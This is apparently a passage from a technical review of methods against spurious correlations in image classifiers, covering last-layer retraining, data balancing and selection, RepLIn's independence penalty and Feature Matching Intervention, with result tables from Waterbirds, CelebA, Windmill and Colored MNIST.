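The network trained only on birds in their usual scenery misclassified most birds in the wrong scenery, but recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned what the birds look like, either in this training or earlier on ImageNet. Its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, gave too much weight to the background.

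Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the representation, discarded the last layer, and trained a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. This takes little computing time, but it still requires some pictures of every combination of class and background.

Izmailov and colleagues used this procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8 percent accuracy on the worst group, while a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group reached 90.6 percent. With new last layers, the two networks reached 91.1 and 90.0 percent, respectively. On all six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after the last layer was replaced. Most of their benefit had come from better last-layer weights rather than a better representation.

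Other researchers then found that a new last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5 to 100 percent of the common ones, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the number of examples constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of networks without a new last layer.

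Retraining the last layer on a held-out set helped significantly only if that set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm if the balance was worse. The resulting worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance as the held-out set. Earlier successes without group labels had relied on data that was balanced in ways that were not obvious. For example, researchers had taken the held-out pictures for Waterbirds from the validation set, in which each class is equally common on land and water. The balance of the data therefore seems to matter more than whether we train the whole network or only the last layer on it.

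This conclusion has limits when the representation mixes object and background. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied pictures made of two halves, an object that determined the label and a digit that was only correlated with it. They replaced each half in turn and measured how much the network's output changed. The object accounted for 69.9 percent of the total change after ordinary training, 81.6 percent after retraining the last layer, and 95.6 percent in a network trained without the correlation.

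Chew and Wang trace the problem to a standard step in image networks, which average each feature over all positions in the picture before the last layer. Individual positions mostly respond to either the object or the digit, but the average combines both. They replaced the average with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it on balanced data together with the last layer. The object's share rose to 95.2 percent. When the correlated factor was the colour of the object itself, the module had no advantage, because the colour and the object were in the same place.

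They also compared training the whole network on balanced data with training only its last part on balanced data. All networks started from random weights, which helps explain the low figures for Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in percent on the groups that break the correlation.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Whole network, equal groups | Whole network, weighted | Last layer only | Attention and last layer |
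|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and digit | 67.5 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Four classes of animals | 39.8 | 59.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Cars in cities | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

Training the whole network on balanced data worked better than training only the last layer on balanced data for four datasets, and worse for CelebA and the cars dataset. On Waterbirds, the difference was less than 2 points.

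An experiment by Luo and colleagues indicates how much a dataset gains from a better representation. They used an image generator to add pictures similar to rare ones to the training set, trained the whole network on the result, and then retrained its last layer on balanced real pictures. They compared it with a network trained without the added pictures, whose last layer was retrained in the same way. The added pictures raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.9 on MetaShift and 18.5 on CelebA. The small gain on Waterbirds suggests that the ordinary representation was already good enough for that dataset.

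Luo and colleagues also retrained the last layer on generated pictures alone, which removes the need for background labels. Their method groups similar pictures within each class and generates the same number for each group. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.1 to 88.6 percent, depending on the number of pictures, while balanced real pictures gave 89.7 percent. On CelebA, generated pictures gave up to 82.6 percent, while real ones gave 62.8. However, they had simplified the retraining procedure for this test. The standard version, which averages over repeated draws of balanced pictures, had reached 88.3 percent on CelebA with real pictures.

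### The pictures within each group

Joint balancing changes how common each group is but not P(X | Y, Z), the distribution of images within each group. If we balance a dataset by discarding images, this is true only if we choose at random which ones to keep.

A data-selection study shows how much this choice matters. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, trained networks on only 10 percent of the Waterbirds training set, or about 480 pictures. Their own method breaks each picture down into visual features such as a beak, a branch or a hand. It then selects pictures one by one, preferring those with features that are still rare in the selection, provided that similar pictures share them. The score of a selection is

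Σ_c log(1 + total strength of feature c),

so another picture of a common feature adds little. The method doesn't use background labels, but 18.8 percent of the pictures it selected were exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, compared with 4.0 percent in a random selection.

To separate the effect of these shares from that of the individual pictures, Zhang and colleagues made three more selections with the same number of pictures in each group. One was random within groups, one contained difficult pictures and one contained easy ones. The last column of the table gives the share of birds that the network classified correctly on all four backgrounds tested. All figures are percentages.

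| Selection | Exceptions | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 18.8 | 68.6 | 86.5 |
| Same groups, random pictures | 18.8 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Same groups, difficult pictures | 18.8 | 52.2 | 73.7 |
| Same groups, easy pictures | 18.8 | 64.0 | 85.8 |

More exceptions raised worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points when the pictures were chosen at random, but not at all when they were difficult. The network trained on difficult pictures was still less sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on the purely random selection, so it probably had more trouble recognising the birds themselves. Difficult pictures may show birds that are small or half hidden. Some may also have the wrong label, since Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains labelling errors.

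The 4.9-point advantage of Zhang and colleagues' method over random pictures from the same groups is less certain than the 11.5-point gap between random and difficult pictures. Their method scores a picture higher for features it shares with its nearest neighbours, and changing the number of neighbours moved worst-group accuracy between 62.8 and 71.5 percent. That 8.7-point range is larger than the method's advantage but smaller than the gap between random and difficult pictures.

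## Can a training method get more out of selected data?

Balancing makes label and background independent in the training data, but it doesn't require the network to represent them separately. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) adds this requirement. Its method, RepLIn, computes a separate representation for each of two factors and penalises the network if the representations vary together across images where the factors don't.

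Balancing also needs a background label for every image. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, try to replace these labels with the predictions of an ordinary classifier.

### Measuring dependence between representations

Suppose the type of bird influences the background, as in Waterbirds. Most training images are observational, but in a smaller group, someone set the background without regard to the bird. RepLIn computes one representation for the bird and one for the background. In the smaller group, bird and background are independent, so correct representations must be independent too. If the representations are dependent there, at least one contains information about the wrong factor.

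RepLIn measures this with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares similarities between images:

1. For every pair of images, calculate how similar their bird representations are, and put the results in a table. Make a second table for the background representations.
2. Shift the numbers in each table so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by (N − 1)², where N is the number of images.

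The result is large if images that are alike in one representation are also alike in the other. For example, suppose there are four images, and the similarity is 1 for two images with the same value and 0 otherwise. After the second step, every entry is 1/2 or −1/2. If the images show each combination of bird and background once, the products cancel and HSIC is 0. If they show two waterbirds on water and two landbirds on land, all 16 products are 1/4 and HSIC is 4/9. Sreekumar and Boddeti normalise the measure, which turns 4/9 into 1. With a suitable definition of similarity, HSIC also detects dependence that a correlation would miss, such as that between a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1 and its square.

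The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + λ_dep · L_dep + λ_self · L_self

- *L_pred* is the usual prediction error for both factors, on all images.
- *L_dep* is the normalised HSIC between the two representations, on interventional images only. In the observational images, bird and background really do vary together, so correct representations of them are dependent.
- *L_self* falls as each representation becomes more dependent on its own factor. Without it, the network could lower L_dep by filling the representations with irrelevant information.

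The penalty works only if the background varies. In a single fixed-background subset, a correct background representation is the same for every image, so its HSIC with any other representation is zero. The bird representation could therefore respond strongly to backgrounds without raising the penalty. Pooling several subsets with the same class mix avoids this problem.

### Why ordinary training keeps a weight on the background

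Sreekumar and Boddeti analyse a linear model in which both factors, A and B, are numbers with an average of zero. B equals w·A in observational data and is independent of A in interventional data. Apart from some scale factors, the image consists of two noisy measurements, X_A = A + noise and X_B = B + noise. The model predicts A as a weighted sum of the two.

In observational data, X_B is a second noisy measurement of A, so using it reduces the error in predicting A. In interventional data, X_B contains no information about A, so any weight on it adds to the error. Ordinary training minimises the average error over both kinds of data, so the weight it gives X_B is a compromise. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that this weight is zero only if all the training data are interventional.

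If w and all the variances are 1, the weight on X_B is (1 − β) / (4 − (1 − β)²), where β is the share of interventional data. The table gives the weights and the mean squared errors.

| Interventional share | Weight on X_A | Weight on X_B | Error on observational data | Error on interventional data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
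| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Resampling here means giving observational and interventional data equal total weight, so it always corresponds to the 50 percent row. It reduces the dependence on B but doesn't remove it. Ignoring B raises the error on observational data from 0.33 to 0.50, as the last row shows.

A linear version of the independence penalty leaves two useful solutions. In the correct one, each representation uses only its own measurement. In the other, they are swapped, so that the model predicts A from X_B and B from X_A. Both give independent representations on interventional data, so the prediction error has to decide between them. Proposition 1 states that the swapped solution has the larger training error if β is at least 1 − 1/|w| and also at least the smaller of

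V_A / (2V_B + V_A) and V_U / (w²·V_A).

Here V_A is the variance of A, V_B is the variance of B under the intervention, and V_U is the variance of the noise in X_A. If these variances and w all equal 1, a third of the data must be interventional.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the same example, the errors for A and B add up to 1 + 2β − β² for the swapped solution and 1 for the correct one, so the correct solution has the lower total error whenever there are any interventional data. With 1 percent interventional data, the difference is only 0.02. Sreekumar and Boddeti found the same pattern in 5,000 simulations with random settings. The swapped solution had the larger average error at every share, but the two errors converged as the share approached zero.

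### Points on a windmill

The Windmill data, which first appeared in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, are points in a plane instead of images. Factor A determines which blades of a windmill a point lies on, and factor B determines whether it is near the centre or further out. The blades are curved, so the boundary for A is complicated, while the boundary for B is a circle. In observational data, B always equals A, so a network can predict A from the distance to the centre. In interventional data, a coin toss sets B, so the distance no longer predicts A.

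In the earlier paper, reliance on the shortcut depended on the difficulty of the task. When the correct boundary was a straight line, networks trained the ordinary way did not rely on the shortcut until the share of interventional points fell to about 1 percent. On Windmill, larger networks relied on the shortcut less than smaller ones did. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary could separate them perfectly, larger networks relied on it more than smaller ones did, especially with few interventional points.

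The table gives the accuracy (%) for A on interventional test points, after training on 40,000 points.

| Training method | 1% interventional | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 76.9 |
| Resampling | 70.2 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Best of six other methods | 73.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| RepLIn | 67.5 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| RepLIn with resampling | 78.4 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |

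RepLIn with resampling did best at every share of interventional data. Without resampling, it did worse than resampling alone when only 1 percent of the data was interventional. Each training batch had 1,000 points, so only about ten were interventional, which is probably too few to measure dependence reliably. The gap between the first two rows at 50 percent is unlikely to mean much, because both methods give the two kinds of data equal weight at that share.

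The improvement on Windmill didn't reduce accuracy on observational data, which was about 96 percent for RepLIn with resampling and 94 to 95 percent for resampling alone. A network loses no accuracy by ignoring B here, because each Windmill point determines its blade exactly, unlike the noisy measurements in the linear model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary networks had to represent A by a single number, while RepLIn used two. Independence was hard to enforce with one.

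Sreekumar and Boddeti also tried a causal graph with five factors and intervened on three of them, one at a time. When half of the data were interventional, RepLIn raised accuracy for one factor from 79.7 to 95.4 percent under one of the interventions. When 10 percent or less of the data were interventional, RepLIn was slightly worse than resampling in most comparisons.

The weights of the two penalties need careful tuning. In a separate test on linear data with 27,748 random settings, raising λ_dep from 0.001 to 1 while keeping λ_self at 0.001 lowered the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. The best combination reached 0.4, whereas a model that ignored B completely would have reached 0.25.

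### Selecting faces by smile and gender

The main test on photographs uses CelebA. The task is to recognise whether a person is smiling, and the other factor is gender. Nobody intervened on anything in these photographs. Sreekumar and Boddeti used a procedure from Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, which draws the labels first and then looks for matching pictures:

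1. Draw "smiling" with a probability of 60 percent.
2. Draw the gender. For the observational set, its probability depends on the first draw. For the "interventional" set, it doesn't.
3. Pick an existing photograph with both labels.

Both sets are therefore selections from the same archive. In the second, smiling and gender are independent, as they would be after joint balancing.

Selecting a photograph of a woman doesn't change her hair, make-up, clothes or setting. These features are harmless if they depend only on gender, because they are then independent of smiling too. But if people of both genders smile more at film premieres than at sports events, the setting remains a clue to smiling, however many men and women the set contains. RepLIn's penalty doesn't address this clue unless the gender representation contains it. Selection also can't separate gender from the features that usually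 accompany it. If men in the archive hardly ever wear make-up, the selected set has few pictures of men in make-up, and we can't tell whether the network responds to gender or to make-up.

Wang and Boddeti concede that data selected in this way don't reflect the true causal relations between the attributes. They say that intervening on gender may be impossible, whereas a photographer could change the subject's hair colour or add glasses. Sreekumar and Boddeti write that the true relation between smiling and gender is unknown. They add that unobserved features of the photographs may be causally related to either factor, which makes this test harder than Windmill.

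The table compares resampling alone with RepLIn, which also used resampling. Both used the same pretrained network to extract features from the photographs. The relative drop is the drop in accuracy from observational to interventional data, as a percentage of the observational accuracy.

| Interventional share | Method | Observational accuracy (%) | Interventional accuracy (%) | Relative drop (%) |
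|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Resampling | 91.8 | 73.4 | 20.0 |
| 5% | RepLIn | 89.8 | 75.8 | 15.7 |
| 20% | Resampling | 90.9 | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| 20% | RepLIn | 86.9 | 80.7 | 7.2 |
| 50% | Resampling | 91.4 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| 50% | RepLIn | 86.0 | 82.0 | 4.7 |

Across all six shares tested, RepLIn's relative drop was 4 to 7 points smaller than resampling's, but much of the difference comes from RepLIn's lower accuracy on observational data. With resampling's observational accuracy, RepLIn's relative drop at a 50 percent share would have been 10.3 percent, so only 1 point of the improvement there comes from better results on interventional data. Some loss on observational data is normal when a network stops using a useful clue, as in the linear model, but the gain on interventional data was never more than 2.4 points.

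Sreekumar and Boddeti also looked at which parts of the photographs the networks used. The network trained with resampling responded to hair and hats, while RepLIn responded more to the area around the lips. Sreekumar and Boddeti chose pictures of smiling people that only RepLIn had classified correctly, so these examples don't show how common the difference is. In a similar experiment on recognising toxic online comments, RepLIn gained less than 1 point on interventional data at any share.

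### Predictions in place of background labels

RepLIn needs labels for both factors. Feature Matching Intervention (FMI) needs only the class labels. Li and Xie explain it with images of the digits 0 and 1, where most 0s are red and most 1s are green. An ordinary classifier will probably go by colour, so its predictions can stand in for the missing colour labels. Suppose there are 500 images of each digit, and 450 of each have the usual colour:

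1. The first classifier outputs "0" for all 500 red images, of which 450 show a 0 and 50 show a 1. For the green images, it outputs "1", and the numbers are reversed.
2. Among the images with the same prediction, keep equal numbers of both digits. This leaves 50 red 0s, 50 red 1s, 50 green 0s and 50 green 1s.
3. Train a second classifier on these 200 images. Colour no longer predicts the digit, but shape still does.

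Li and Xie describe this as emulating a perfect intervention on the spurious feature. It makes colour independent of the label, but unlike a true intervention on colour, it also makes the two digits equally common.

Their theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The first classifier relies on the spurious feature.
- A linear boundary in the true feature determines the label, apart from random errors at a constant rate below 50 percent, and the image is an invertible function of both features.
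- The settings in which the classifier may have to work include all interventions on either feature.
- Both features can vary in every direction around zero, over the same range in every setting.

They also exclude hidden confounders. The theorem states that the best linear classifier on the subsample has the lowest possible worst-case error over all settings. In the subsample, the spurious feature is independent of the label. According to the proof, it is also independent of the true feature, so every combination of the two features can occur. A classifier that gave any weight to the spurious feature would misclassify some of these combinations.

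The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proof. According to one step, the best classifier in every setting agrees with the true boundary on all possible images. The first classifier is supposed to be the best one for the training data and to use only colour. Colour and shape would then have to agree in every training image, so no subsample could separate them. The method needs a first classifier that relies on an imperfect clue and therefore makes mistakes.

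One of Li and Xie's experiments meets this need. In artificial data modelled on cows and camels, the background signal was 100 times as strong as the animal signal and matched the animal in 95 to 99 percent of training examples. The animal signal alone was enough for perfect classification, but models trained the ordinary way didn't learn to use it. Their average test error was 41 percent, compared with zero for models trained with FMI.

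### If the first classifier has learned the right feature

FMI removes whatever the first classifier has learned, even when that is the right feature. This happened in experiments on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can predict at most 75 percent of them. Colour agrees with the label in 90, 80 or 10 percent of images, depending on the setting. Li and Xie trained on two settings and tested on the third.

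| Colour agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label in test | Ordinary training (%) | FMI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 72.9 | 51.3 |
| 45% | 90% | 71.6 | 22.3 |

In the first row, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The ordinary classifier learned colour and got almost 90 percent of the test images wrong. FMI helped in this case.

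In the second row, colour was useless in training, so the ordinary classifier learned shape. FMI then balanced shape against the label, which left nothing to learn from, and the second classifier did about as well as guessing. In the third row, the ordinary classifier also learned shape. After FMI balanced shape against the label, the only remaining clue was that colour disagreed with the label in 55 percent of the training images. A classifier that relied on this clue would be right on only 10 percent of the test images, which probably explains why FMI did so much worse than guessing.

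Li and Xie acknowledge that FMI has no advantage when the spurious signal is weak, and they suggest testing the first classifier before using it. The test requires images from a second setting and compares how often each label occurs in the two settings among images that received the same prediction. If the proportions differ significantly, the first classifier has learned a spurious feature and FMI is appropriate. If they don't, Li and Xie recommend keeping the ordinary classifier, as they do for the training data in the third row. But the test can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes between the two settings.

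FMI's results also depend on how one chooses among trained models. The table uses validation images from the training settings, and there FMI averages 33.8 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary training. When Li and Xie left out one training setting at a time for validation, FMI reached 57.9 percent in the first case and had the higher average, 44.1 percent compared with 37.7 percent for ordinary training. With a single training setting, FMI's accuracy was 30.7 percent when the validation images came from that setting and 71.1 percent when they came from the test setting. The second figure is close to the maximum of 75 percent, but reaching it requires labelled images in which the spurious correlation has already changed.

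On Waterbirds, FMI scored 64.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for ordinary training. Li and Xie write that it consistently outperformed the other methods, but one of those methods scored 68.6 percent in their own results. They also describe the data inconsistently. They describe the test images as landbirds on water in one passage and as images with land backgrounds in another, and they state in one caption that all the training images have water backgrounds. If so, the training images form a fixed-background subset, and the type of background can't be the feature that the first classifier learned.

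### What each method has to know

The methods replace one kind of knowledge with another.

| Method | Labels | Causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Joint balancing | Class and background | Whether the causal graph meets the conditions for balancing |
| RepLIn | Both factors, and which images are interventional | Which factor someone set, and its direct causes |
| FMI | Class only | No detailed graph, but the first classifier must have learned the spurious feature |

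RepLIn may fail if this knowledge is wrong. For example, if the assumed graph reverses the arrow between bird and background, the training leaves out the independence penalty it should include. Sreekumar and Boddeti expect the method to remain useful if an intervention only weakens the dependence between the factors, but they didn't test this.

If the "interventional" group consists of selected photographs, RepLIn's training also doesn't check whether a real intervention would have produced the same group.

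FMI needs neither the background labels nor the detailed graph, but it cannot tell from the training images which feature is spurious. Suppose the images show red and green tomatoes instead of digits, and the label is "ripe" or "unripe". Colour is the right feature here. The first classifier would still learn colour, as it did with the digits, and FMI would train the second classifier to ignore it.
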